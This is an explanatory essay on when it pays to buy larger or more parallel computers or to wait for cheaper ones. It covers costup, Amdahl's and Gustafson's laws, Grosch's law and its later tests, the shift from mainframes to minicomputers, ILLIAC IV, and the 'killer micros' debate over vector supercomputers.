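# When it pays to build larger or more parallel computers instead of waiting for better parts

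## How cost and speedup decide between more machines and better ones

Anyone who needs more computing has three ways to get it. They can buy a more powerful processor or machine, which engineers call scaling up. They can join more processors or machines of the same kind, which is called scaling out. Or they can wait, because the same money usually buys a faster computer a few years later. Experts have advised waiting when the purchase is very large. In *Ultracomputers*, the computer designer Gordon Bell (1992) called it foolish for governments to buy the highly parallel machines then on sale. He expected that in three years a computer with a peak speed of a trillion operations a second would cost $30 million, the normal price of a supercomputer.

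Buyers usually compare the options by price-performance, the computing performance that a unit of money buys. In scientific computing and AI, performance normally means FLOP/s. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.3, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. A machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s and costs $20,000 offers 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The number on a specification sheet is a peak, though. The research group Epoch AI warns in *Chip performance per dollar*, a price series covering 24 AI chips, that actual performance depends on the software, the memory and the network between chips, and can differ substantially from the sheet.

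Price-performance is almost enough to judge a faster processor, since most programs run faster on it without changes. Adding processors is harder to judge because the speedup depends on the job. Eight processors have eight times the peak FLOP/s of one, but they finish a job eight times as fast only if it splits into eight equal parts that never wait for each other.

### Speedup and costup

Speedup is how many times faster a job finishes on N processors than on one. Parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by N. Eight processors that finish a job in a quarter of the time have a speedup of 4 and an efficiency of 50%.

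In the University of Illinois lecture notes *Parallel Numerical Algorithms*, Heath attributes the lost half to uneven division of the work, idle processors, and overhead, which is extra work, such as passing messages, that a single processor wouldn't have to do. Efficiency occasionally exceeds 100%. This happens when the data are too big for one processor's fast memory but each processor's share fits, so each processor in the group runs faster than one working alone.

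*Cost-Effective Parallel Computing* (Wood and Hill, 1995) defines the costup of a parallel machine as its price divided by the price of the same machine with one processor. The parallel machine is cost-effective when its speedup exceeds its costup, even if the speedup is far below the number of processors. An efficiency of 50% therefore doesn't mean that someone buying a whole machine has wasted half the money. Someone who rents processors by the hour does waste about half, because the bill is proportional to the number of processors times the hours. Running a job on eight processors with a speedup of 4 doubles its price.

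In an invented example, the parts that all the processors share (memory, disks, cabinet, power supply) cost $80,000, and each processor costs $20,000. The machine costs $100,000 with one processor and $240,000 with eight, so the costup for eight is 2.4. With N processors, the costup is 0.8 + 0.2N. If the eight-processor machine achieves a speedup of 3, it delivers 3/2.4 = 1.25 times the performance per dollar of the one-processor machine, even though its parallel efficiency is only 37.5%.

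Wood and Hill did the same calculation with actual 1994 prices from the computer maker Silicon Graphics, for machines with 512 megabytes of memory. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Processors | Costup (the speedup to beat) | Efficiency at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.6 | 27% |

Each processor beyond the eighth added only about 22% of the price of the one-processor machine, because memory made up much of the price and splitting a job among N processors rarely multiplies the memory it needs by N. Designers of the time had a rule of thumb that each million instructions per second of processing power called for one megabyte of memory. Wood and Hill reversed the rule, arguing that a buyer who has already paid for the memory should have enough processing power to match it, using several processors if one cannot supply enough.

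Wood and Hill acknowledged a large gap in their calculation: it left out software, because they knew of no uncontroversial way to measure what software costs. Rewriting a difficult program to run in parallel could easily cost more than the extra processors if the program has few users. The hardware side of the argument has become stronger since then. In course notes for *CS 757 Parallel Computer Architecture*, Hill (2012) remarked that chips with several processors on one piece of silicon have even lower costups than the 1994 machines.

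Because memory affects the costup so much, its price helps determine how many processors a machine should have, and that price does not always fall. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, put worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369% more than a year earlier, on shipments only about 4% larger, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times what it was. Ferreira's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026) reports that the shortage tripled the cost of memory-heavy server nodes. If the shared parts of the invented machine tripled in price to $240,000, the costup of eight processors would drop from 2.4 to about 1.5. Extra processors would then be a better buy, even though every version of the machine would be worse value than before.

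A cluster in which every machine has its own memory gets no such discount. Each added machine costs full price and the network adds to the total, so the costup of N machines is N or slightly more. Scaling out then needs another justification, usually that the job finishes sooner or would not fit on one machine.

### Amdahl's law

A buyer can work out the costup from a price list, but the speedup depends on the job. The standard way to estimate it goes back to a 1967 conference paper by the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in production programs were spent managing data, and that this work seemed to be inherently sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Even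 with unlimited processors for everything else, the job could then run only five to seven times faster.

Amdahl wrote down no equation. The formula that now carries his name uses the parallel fraction f, the share of a job's work that processors can divide among themselves:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If a job takes one hour on one processor and a fraction f of it can be divided evenly among N processors, the divided part takes f/N hours and the rest still takes 1 − f hours. The speedup therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large N is.

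| Parallel fraction f | Speedup, N = 8 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 7.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 8.0 | 99 | 909 | 10,000 |

A thousand processors reach 50% efficiency, a speedup of 500, only when f is about 0.999. The one thousandth of the work that can't be divided wastes half the machine's capacity. The same fraction hardly matters with eight processors, so a program can look perfectly parallel on a small machine and fall far short of the ideal speedup on a large one.

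Under Amdahl's law, if a job with f = 0.9 runs on the invented machine, the ratio of speedup to costup is highest at six processors. The speedup there is 4 and the costup is 2, so a dollar buys twice as much performance as it does with one processor. The ratio falls back to 1 at thirty-six processors, where speedup and costup both equal 8. Between six and thirty-six processors, the machine still passes Wood and Hill's test, but each added processor lowers its price-performance. Because the test compares the whole machine with a single processor, a buyer can't use it to decide whether the next processor is worth its $20,000.

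### Gustafson's answer

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size, but the size can matter more than any other factor. Heath works through a simple case, adding up a list of numbers. Each processor sums its own share, and then the processors combine their subtotals in pairs. Heath's formula for the efficiency of N processors adding n numbers is 1/(1 + (N log N)/n). A thousand processors adding ten thousand numbers are about 50% efficient, because combining the subtotals takes as long as the summing. With a million numbers, they are 99% efficient.

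People who get a larger computer do tend to give it larger problems. This was the point of Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, a two-page note from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Scientists with more processors use a finer grid or more time steps, and they adjust these until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. As a first approximation the parallel part of the work grows in proportion to N, while loading the program, reading input and other serial chores take the same time as before. So Gustafson held the running time fixed instead of the problem. If f is now the share of time that the *parallel* machine spends on divisible work, a single processor would need (1 − f) + fN times as long for the same job, and that is the speedup:

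S(N) = (1 − f) + fN

This is a straight line with no ceiling. For f = 0.99 and a thousand processors it gives 990, where Amdahl's formula gives 91.

On a machine with 1,024 processors, Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021 for a calculation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. With those shares, Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The results are still consistent with Amdahl's formula, because f means different things in the two formulas. Gustafson's f is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, where the divisible work takes about a thousandth as long as on one processor. Measured on one processor, as Amdahl's formula requires, a serial share of 0.4% becomes about 0.0004%, and the formula also gives 1,020. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's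 Law*, concluded that the two laws are identical and that the public argument over them came from misunderstanding both.

The remaining disagreement is over whether users want bigger simulations or the same answers sooner, and the Sandia group's measurements are better evidence on this than either formula. In *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner measured the speedup for both uses. When the problem grew with the machine, so that each processor's share stayed fixed, the machine was 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast as one processor, close to the ideal of 1,024. When the total problem size stayed fixed, it was 502 to 637 times as fast, or about a half to five-eighths of the ideal.

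*Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 NASA report, points out that in many scientific algorithms the work grows faster than the size of the problem. For example, doubling the width of two square matrices makes multiplying them take eight times as many operations. Even with perfect efficiency and a speedup of a thousand, a thousand processors can therefore multiply matrices only ten times as wide as one processor can in the same time, which may be less than the user hoped for.

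### The scale exponent

Everything so far has compared one processor with several of the same kind. Scaling up raises a separate issue, which is how much more performance a more expensive single machine delivers. For machines on sale at the same time, a power law is a convenient description:

performance = constant × cost^β

The scale exponent β describes how a computer's performance grows with its price. Suppose a buyer can choose between sixteen small machines and one large machine that costs sixteen times as much as each of them. If β is 2, the large machine is 256 times as powerful as a small one, so it outperforms all sixteen even if they share the work perfectly. If β is 1, the two options have equal peak performance, but the large machine is faster on any job that cannot be completely divided. If β is 0.5, the large machine is only four times as powerful as a small one, so the sixteen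 small ones together have four times its peak performance for the same money.

Amdahl took β to be 2, so doubling the hardware in one system should give four times the performance. This relationship, known as Grosch's law, held for the mainframes of the day. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and gave 1.8 times the performance. The pair fails Wood and Hill's test because its speedup of 1.8 is less than its costup of 2.2. The single larger system would also give more performance with less hardware.

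Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, assumed that the performance of one core (a complete processor on a chip that may hold several) grows as the square root of the area or power devoted to it. This corresponds to a value of 0.5, with chip resources in place of dollars. The assumption follows chip designers' observation that single cores give diminishing returns as they get bigger, which Hill and Marty (2017) call Pollack's rule in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*.

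Under such a rule, many small cores are not always best. On a chip with room for sixteen small cores, Hill and Marty found that a job with f = 0.5 runs best on a single huge core, which is four times as fast as a small one. With f = 0.9, eight cores of double size are best, with a speedup of 6.7. With f = 0.975, the sixteen small cores are best, with a speedup of 11.6. One machine at N times the price beats N small ones when N^β is larger than the speedup the small ones achieve together. A job that divides badly can therefore justify a big machine even when a low β makes it poor value per unit of peak performance.

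### What waiting does to the price

The third option depends on the doubling time, the time price-performance takes to double. If it is D years, a fixed amount of performance will cost 2^(−t/D) times today's price after t years. The table applies this to a machine that costs $1 million today. The 1.7-year row uses Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips sold since 2023. The last two rows use older Epoch AI estimates for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimates a doubling time of 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs of their time.

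| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $500,000 | $125,000 | $31,000 |
| 1.7 years | $665,000 | $294,000 | $130,000 |
| 2.07 years | $715,000 | $366,000 | $187,000 |
| 2.95 years | $791,000 | $494,000 | $309,000 |

A small difference in doubling time makes a large difference after five years, and the estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates recent growth at 49% a year after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

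Performance per dollar improves in steps rather than along a smooth curve, because most of the gain comes from new chips and little from price cuts on existing ones. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at $30,000 that year and $26,000 in 2025. That is a fall of 13%, whereas doubling performance per dollar every 1.7 years through price cuts alone would have required a fall of 56%. Newer chips cost more but did far more, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Across all the chips sold, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as the new generation took over. A buyer who waits from the middle of a chip generation to its end therefore gains very little.

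Sometimes the price even goes up. The hourly rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), apparently because customers could not get enough of the newer chips. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Such swings are large compared with the long-run change over a few months, so the table is a better guide to a delay of three years than to one of three months.

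On the invented machine, eight processors give a speedup of 3 today for $240,000. If one-processor machines at $100,000 doubled in speed every 1.7 years, one of them would match that speed in about 2.7 years. The buyer who scales out today therefore pays $140,000 extra, plus the cost of making the program parallel, to have the answers about 2.7 years earlier. That is cheap for many buyers. But when a single computation will run for years, starting later on a faster machine can finish it sooner, and the same arithmetic gives a formula for the best date to begin.

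## Mainframes, when one large computer was cheaper than many small ones

In the 1950s and 1960s, businesses ran mainframes, big central computers that several departments shared. A buyer who needed more computing usually did best to get one larger machine, because a large mainframe gave more computing per dollar than a small one. The best-known estimate of the difference comes from a 1953 paper by the computer scientist Herbert Grosch, quoted in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*. Grosch estimated that a multiplication cost four cents on a desk calculator, while a large electronic machine did a million in an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent. He concluded that calculating ten times as cheaply requires calculating a hundred times as fast, a rule that became known as Grosch's law.

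The rule is equivalent to the scale exponent (β) of 2 that Amdahl assumed. If a machine is 100 times as fast and each calculation costs a tenth as much, an hour on it costs 100 × 1/10 = 10 times as much. Ten times the price therefore buys 100, or 10^2, times the performance.

A large machine that rented for four times as much as a small one would do sixteen times the work. Even if it sat idle three-quarters of the time, it would do as much as four small machines that divided the work perfectly.

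Grosch had very little data. In a later column, *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting the line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. The points stood for log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and a few one-off computers such as ENIAC, and he described the prices of the one-off machines as the wildest guesswork. A line from log tables to ENIAC is weak evidence for a buyer choosing between two electronic computers on sale in the same year.

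### Knight's 225 computers

Kenneth Knight of Stanford made the first large test in *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966), which compared 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. He estimated how long each one would take to run a million typical operations, including time the processor spent waiting for input and output. He took the mix of operations from real programs, using about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems and over a million from nine business programs such as payroll and inventory control. He then adjusted the result for memory size. He found no way to measure the effect of memory size, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people for their opinions.

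Knight fitted a straight line to the logarithms of performance P, in operations per second, and C, the seconds of machine time that a dollar bought. For scientific work he got

ln C = constant for the year − 0.519 ln P

The price of a second of computing therefore rose as P^0.519, so β was 1/0.519, or 1.93. For business work the exponent was 0.459 and β was 2.18. Both values of β are close to Grosch's 2.

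Three IBM machines from Knight's list show the size of the effect. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Machine | Introduced | Scientific operations per second | Seconds per dollar | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 1620 | October 1959 | 95 | 332 | 31,000 |
| IBM 7090 | November 1959 | 97,350 | 9.7 | 948,000 |
| IBM Stretch | May 1961 | 371,700 | 2.1 | 772,000 |

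The 7090 cost 34 times as much as the 1620 and was about a thousand times as fast, which is close to the square of the cost ratio. Thirty-four 1620s would have cost the same as one 7090 and done about a thirtieth of its work.

Stretch cost 4.7 times as much as the 7090 but was 3.8 times as fast, although it came out a year and a half later. Knight found the same problem in the Univac LARC and in the computers of SAGE, the American air-defence system. Each set a speed record but gave fewer operations per dollar than smaller machines. He concluded that the law holds only up to a point, because extra speed becomes very expensive at the limit of what engineers know how to build.

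Knight's exponents also depend on which machines he kept. After a first fit, he dropped the machines that fell well short of the curve for their year and fitted it again, because he wanted to describe the best technology on sale. In 2016, Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, refitted the published figures in *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* and also looked at a second dataset of Knight's with 63 later machines.

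| Data | Knight's β | Jones's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to early 1960s, business | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| 1950s to early 1960s, scientific | 1.93 | 3.56 |
| 1963 to 1967, both kinds of work | 2.5 and 3.1 | 2.85 and 2.94 |

Jones could not explain the gap in the scientific row and wrote that one of the two men must have made a big mistake. He mentions no pruning of weak machines, which may be part of the reason. He also concluded that Grosch's law had broken down by 1963. Computing power no longer rose with the exact square of cost, but an exponent near 3 favours large machines even more than an exponent of 2. On either man's figures, a buyer in the 1960s had good reason to choose a larger machine, except at the very fastest end of the range.

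Waiting was also attractive because computers were improving quickly. Knight estimated that between 1950 and 1962, operations per dollar rose by an average of 81% a year for scientific work and 87% for business work. The shifts in his published equations compound to only about 55% a year at a given rent, but that still doubles performance in about nineteen months. He warned that by the time most users bought a system, it was already far inferior to the newest ones.

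### Why later studies disagreed

Researchers stopped agreeing about the exponent once smaller computers came on the market. Cale, Gremillion and McKenney (1979), in *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, rejected a single exponent as too simplistic to mean anything. They predicted a system's price from several hardware characteristics and found two markets. Prices of large general-purpose systems followed a stable pattern, while prices of small business computers were hard to predict.

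Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers into groups by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. To see how both can be true, suppose small machines cost $50,000 and $100,000 and deliver 1 and 4 units of performance, while mainframes cost $1 million and $2 million and deliver 20 and 80. Within each group, doubling the price quadruples the performance, so β is 2. But the cheaper mainframe costs twenty times as much as the cheapest small machine and is twenty times as fast, so between the groups β is 1. Fitting a line to all four points gives a β of about 1.05. At these prices, the larger mainframe delivers more performance per dollar than the smaller one, but no more than a roomful of $100,000 machines.

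In *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, Kang and colleagues (1986) found different slopes for different classes of computer. They concluded that Grosch's law no longer applied to minicomputers, the smaller, cheaper machines that had spread since the mid-1960s.

The choice of which variable to predict matters as much as the grouping, because random scatter flattens a regression line. Suppose performance is truly proportional to price, the logarithms of both vary equally, and scatter reduces the correlation between them to 0.8. A regression of price on performance then has a slope of 0.8, which a researcher would read as β = 1/0.8 = 1.25, an economy of scale. A regression of performance on price gives β = 0.8, a diseconomy. Narrow groups can make this worse, because any errors in the performance figures are a larger share of the variation within a group than across the whole market.

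Knight predicted price from performance, which pushes β up. His published test statistics can be used to estimate that predicting performance from price would have given a β of about 1.7 for scientific work and 1.5 for business work. His pruning probably raised those figures too, by removing scatter. Still, the direction of the regression alone cannot account for the economies of scale in his data.

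Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, concluded that computers had constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought twice the performance. Bakos and Kemerer (1991), in *Recent Applications of Economic Theory in Information Technology Research*, report that Mendelson used the same data as the earlier studies and found that constant returns plus random noise fitted them as well as the earlier explanation did. This falls short of proving constant returns, because it leaves open which explanation is right.

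A trained economist, in a letter to the journal titled *Grosch's Law* (1988), called the argument a tautology because Mendelson had assumed constant returns and then found them. The complaint is only partly fair, because a researcher who wants to learn whether noise alone can produce an apparent economy of scale has to start from a model without one.

Two further studies used other methods, and neither found an advantage for large machines. *Computer hardware performance* (1989) analysed mainframes and superminis (the most powerful minicomputers) from 1981 to 1985. It estimated a production function, which predicts output from inputs, and a cost function, which predicts cost from output. The cost function was estimated with both purchase and lease prices. The study found no economies of scale. Barron (1988), in *Some New Results in Testing for Economies of Scale in Computing*, tried a new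 form of the model on systems available in 1985 and in 1988. According to the abstract of the version published in 1992, the 1988 data showed statistically significant diseconomies of scale, so larger systems had become worse value than smaller ones.

It is therefore very unlikely that an exponent near 2 held across the whole market in the 1980s. It is much less clear when it stopped holding. Jones, writing on Shape of Code in 2025, considers the public data after Knight's too sparse for a reliable answer.

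### Manufacturing cost or pricing policy

All these studies used the prices that manufacturers charged, which may have had little to do with what the machines cost to make. Knight raised the possibility that prices fitted Grosch's law because manufacturers had used it to set rents, since the law was popular and computers were hard to price. Grosch partly agreed. He wrote that the law had fitted for decades "not entirely because it was used for pricing", which had made it a self-fulfilling prophecy. His other explanation was that programmers given a faster machine pass some of the extra power on to their boss and keep the rest to play with.

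Some indirect evidence supports the pricing explanation. Kang and colleagues found that their model improved when it included whether a machine was made by IBM or compatible with IBM's. Compatibility matters to customers with existing IBM programs, and a manufacturer can charge for it even if it adds nothing to hardware costs. Jones notes that Knight never explained where his rental figures came from, and that vendors in a rental market could be very flexible about price.

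Large machines probably did have some real cost advantage, since a single installation avoids duplicate equipment and overheads. We don't know how much of the exponent this explains, because there are no reliable figures for the cost of designing and building the machines. Whether the advantage came from lower costs or from the manufacturer's pricing hardly mattered to a buyer in 1960, who paid the same rent either way, but it affected how long the advantage would last. A manufacturer can keep small computers expensive to protect its large ones only until a competitor sells a cheap small computer.

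### Minicomputers and microprocessors

Cheap small computers arrived in the mid-1960s. Peak and Azadmanesh (1997), in *Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing*, give a typical mainframe price of $500,000 to $2 million, against about $25,000 for the PDP-8, an early minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation. If Grosch's law had held across that price range, a $500,000 mainframe would have been 400 times as fast as a PDP-8 and given twenty times the computing per dollar. Even then, a department whose work fitted on a PDP-8 would have paid less for a mainframe only if it split the price evenly with at least twenty others.

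*An Analysis of Computer Decentralization* (d'Oliveira, 1977) cites an estimate that the components needed for sharing would make up about 65% of the hardware cost of one large time-sharing system, on which many people work at once. A large enough machine can still be the better buy despite that overhead if β is 2, but not if β is 1.

d'Oliveira examined about forty cases, mostly of organisations that had moved work from a central computer to smaller ones. Many came from trade journals or a manufacturer's marketing department, so failures are probably under-represented. The price of the smallest usable system had fallen in a decade from $150,000 to less than $15,000, and this often mattered more than price-performance. In 1969, the managers of a chemical plant refused to spend $1.8 million on a central control system, although they accepted a study showing that the savings would justify it.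 Three years later they approved a distributed system whose first stage cost less than $100,000 and would be partly running, and paying for itself, within six months.

Other buyers wanted a fixed bill. The actuaries of an insurance company had paid a time-sharing service by use and turned down jobs that would take too long. Once they owned a minicomputer, they let it run for four or five hours at a time. A chemist at Berkeley calculated that a minicomputer gave him three times as much computing per dollar as the laboratory's CYBER 7600, one of the big scientific machines of the day, though d'Oliveira calls that calculation debatable. Citibank's complaint was that a simple request to the central computing department for information passed through a dozen people and took ten days.

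Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, cut the minimum price of a computer again. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, notes that by 1980 a complete small system with a disk, terminal and printer cost less than $6,000. A department could buy one out of its own budget, sometimes without top management knowing. Central computing departments had dominated from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, and until the late 1970s almost everyone who wrote on the subject agreed that centralising saved money.

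Hardware was also becoming a smaller share of computing costs. King cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who estimated that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955 and expected software to cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985. On that forecast, halving the hardware bill would cut the combined total by only 5%. King argued that the dispute between central and local computing was mainly about who controlled the computers, and that people often used cost arguments to disguise this.

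Grosch thought his law still held after minicomputers arrived. He argued that a $5,000 desktop machine runs out of work in less than a second. Once the owner adds disks, memory, printers and software to keep it busy, it costs more than $5,000, and his law applies again. He was right that a system costs far more than its processor. Peak and Azadmanesh cite estimates from the mid-1990s that put the full cost of owning a networked personal computer as high as $50,000 over five years, and desktop computing at 2.8 times the cost of mainframe computing. But much of that money went on support and administration, which is a reason to manage computers centrally but little evidence that one big processor beats many small ones.

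Buyers moved to small machines anyway. In Peak and Azadmanesh's American sales figures, mainframes had almost the whole market until 1964. Adjusted for inflation, mainframe sales stopped growing in about 1976 and stayed roughly flat until 1994. Mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers had nearly equal shares around 1984, and by about 1990 microcomputers were clearly ahead. Mainframe sales did pick up in the early 1980s, when companies wanted large central databases that most minicomputers could not handle, but they fell again after 1988. Peak and Azadmanesh interpret these shifts as a recurring cycle between central and dispersed computing, though two swings in 36 years are little evidence for a cycle.

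They also describe companies moving their servers, the small computers that users share over a network, into central data centres. In 1994, fewer than 1% of the research firm Gartner's large corporate clients kept servers there. A year later nearly all did, and by 1996 an estimated 60% of the data centres held ten or more. The clients wanted better support, protection against theft and tighter control of costs.

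## Microprocessors against vector supercomputers, 1983 to 1997

Scientists who needed the fastest computers kept buying large machines after businesses had begun moving to small ones. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) describes supercomputers as the last part of the computer industry that cheap microprocessors transformed. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, these scientists usually chose vector supercomputers. The leading maker was Cray Research, which the designer Seymour Cray founded in 1972.

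### Vector machines and their cost

A vector processor can add whole columns of numbers with one instruction, while an ordinary processor needs a separate instruction for each pair. The Cray-1 of 1976 could add up to 64 pairs per instruction. Its adder took in a new pair at every tick of the clock, before it had finished the previous ones, so a long column yielded one sum per tick. The clock ticked 80 million times a second, so with the adder and the multiplier both busy, the machine's peak was 160 million FLOP/s.

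Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so 80 million additions a second require 240 million memory transfers a second. Bell's history *Supercomputers* (2014) explains that one bank of the Cray-1's memory could make only 20 million transfers a second. The machine therefore had sixteen banks working at once.

The circuits were expensive too. Cray used emitter-coupled logic, which switches very fast but gives off a lot of heat and takes up much more chip area. The designers packed the chips closely to keep the wires short, and cooled the racks with refrigerant. Cray Research sold about 80 of the machines at $5 million to $8 million each, so each buyer paid a noticeable share of the design costs.

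Even so, the Cray-1 was good value. The National Research Council estimated that a unit of computing cost roughly as much on it as on the Apple II, a home computer with the best price-performance of the time. The scale exponent between the two machines was therefore about 1, meaning that cost rose roughly in proportion to performance. A buyer could not use thousands of Apple IIs instead, because nobody knew how to make them work together on one problem.

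### ILLIAC IV, an early failure

Engineers had already tried to reach such speeds by running many processors in parallel. In the mid-1960s Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois began work on ILLIAC IV, funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). *The ILLIAC IV computer*, by Barnes, Brown and colleagues, describes a design with 256 processing elements. Each would execute 4 million instructions a second, for a total of about a billion. To save money, the elements shared one control unit, which sent the same instruction to all of them at once, and each element applied it to its own data.

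Hord (1982), in *The ILLIAC IV*, gives the figures below, except for the last row, which follows from them.

| | Plan in 1966 | Machine as built |
|---|---|---|
| Processing elements | 256 | 64 |
| Clock | 25 MHz | 13 MHz |
| Instructions per second | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Cost | $8 million | $31 million |
| Cost per million instructions per second | $8,000 | $155,000 |

*A Description of the ILLIAC IV* (Chen, 1967), a confidential IBM memo from May 1967, reported that a quarter of the machine would cost $7.6 million, nearly the original estimate for the whole, and would arrive in 1969. It reached NASA's Ames Research Center in California in 1972. A year later it could run programs, but most of the results were wrong. In the summer of 1975 engineers spent four months finding thousands of manufacturing faults and replacing 110,000 unreliable resistors, and NASA declared the machine operational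 that November. Users then got 60 to 80 good hours a week, while maintenance and breakdowns took up another 44.

The textbook chapter *Historical Perspective and Further Reading* is even more critical of ILLIAC IV, reporting a best performance of 15 million FLOP/s against the 1,000 million its designers had predicted. The 15 million figure counts only arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, whereas Hord's figure counts instructions of every kind. Hord was more favourable, and wrote in 1982 that ILLIAC IV was still the fastest computer for certain classes of problem.

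Most of the delay came from the circuits. Texas Instruments had promised chips with twenty logic gates each but could not make them work, so the project fell back on chips with seven. These took up more space on the circuit boards, which left no room for the memory that the contractor had spent two years and about a million dollars adapting. The change of chips probably delayed the project by two years in all. Lawrence Roberts, who had directed the ARPA office in charge, later concluded that the project should have used older, widely available circuits.

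The Cray-1 shipped a few months after ILLIAC IV became usable. It had a similar peak speed and cost about a quarter as much or less, partly because Cray Research spread its development costs over some 80 machines, while the government paid for all of ILLIAC IV's development to get a single machine.

### Cheap processors and the speedup prize

Microprocessors let builders of parallel machines use a processor that someone else had already designed and debugged. In 1983 a group at the California Institute of Technology finished the Cosmic Cube, which joined 64 small computers built around Intel microprocessors. Each had its own memory and a direct link to six others, so a message needed at most six steps to reach any of them. In his timeline, Bell credits the Cosmic Cube with fifty times the cost-performance of a Cray-1, but he gives no measurements to support this. The machine's cheap network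 mattered as much as its cheap processors. Companies such as Intel and nCUBE soon sold machines built on the same plan.

In the early 1980s most experts still doubted that large numbers of processors would help. Based on Amdahl's law, they expected parallel machines to speed up many important programs by a few tens of times, or a few hundred at most. Alan Karp of IBM was tired of hearing about million-processor designs when nobody had shown good results on much smaller machines, so he offered $100 to the first person to achieve a speedup of 200 on a real problem. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* reports that he told a reporter he was offering the prize because he didn't think anyone could do it, and had kept it to $100 in case someone did.

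Gordon Bell added a $1,000 annual prize of his own for the best speedup. Seven teams entered in 1987. Most reported speedups between 2.5 and 16, and one group reached 40 and 100 on two programs. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes with a 1,024-processor nCUBE. Bell and colleagues report that it achieved speedups of 400 to 600 on three programs.

This answered Amdahl's argument, but it didn't make the nCUBE fast. Each processor ran at only about 0.35 million FLOP/s, so all 1,024 together had a little over twice the peak speed of a Cray-1, by then an eleven-year-old design. The fastest program honoured that year was an atmospheric model running on a newer Cray. To compete with such machines, the builders needed faster microprocessors.

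### The killer micros debate

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory and a large buyer of Crays, wrote in an internet discussion group that the best microprocessors now beat supercomputers on scalar code, which handles one number at a time. McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, replied that this had been fairly obvious for some time and missed the purpose of a supercomputer, and a long argument followed.

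Brooks estimated that a desktop machine with one of the newest microprocessors gave about 70 times as much scalar computing per dollar as a supercomputer, and 3 to 7 times as much even on programs well suited to vectors. Livermore's researchers were already buying such machines in large numbers. He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-produced microprocessors, with custom hardware only in the network and a few supporting parts. Eric Raymond, a programmer, gave an economic reason to expect this. Makers of mass-market chips could spread their development costs over a huge number of buyers, so they could afford to develop the technology more aggressively than anyone else.

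Growth rates that Bell published three years later support this. The clock speed of vector machines rose by at most 14% a year, and their makers doubled the number of processors every four or five years, which he counted as another 18%, for a combined rate of about 35% a year. Microprocessors were improving by 60% a year. At those rates, one microprocessor's speed relative to a whole vector supercomputer doubles about every four years.

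Most of the objections concerned memory. McCalpin, then at Florida State University, pointed out that a single vector pipeline needs 24 bytes from memory per clock cycle. He doubted that ordinary programs could use that much bandwidth, and if they couldn't, makers of mass-market chips had a financial reason to leave the extra bandwidth out. Robert Colwell of the computer maker Multiflow added that supercomputers were expensive because of the memory that kept their arithmetic units busy, and that microprocessor makers would have to pay for the same thing to get the same results. Philip Naecker, a consultant, had already found that benchmarks could mislead. One workstation had benchmarked at 12 to 14 times the speed of an older minicomputer, but it ran real work only about half as fast as that suggested, which he attributed mainly to its memory system.

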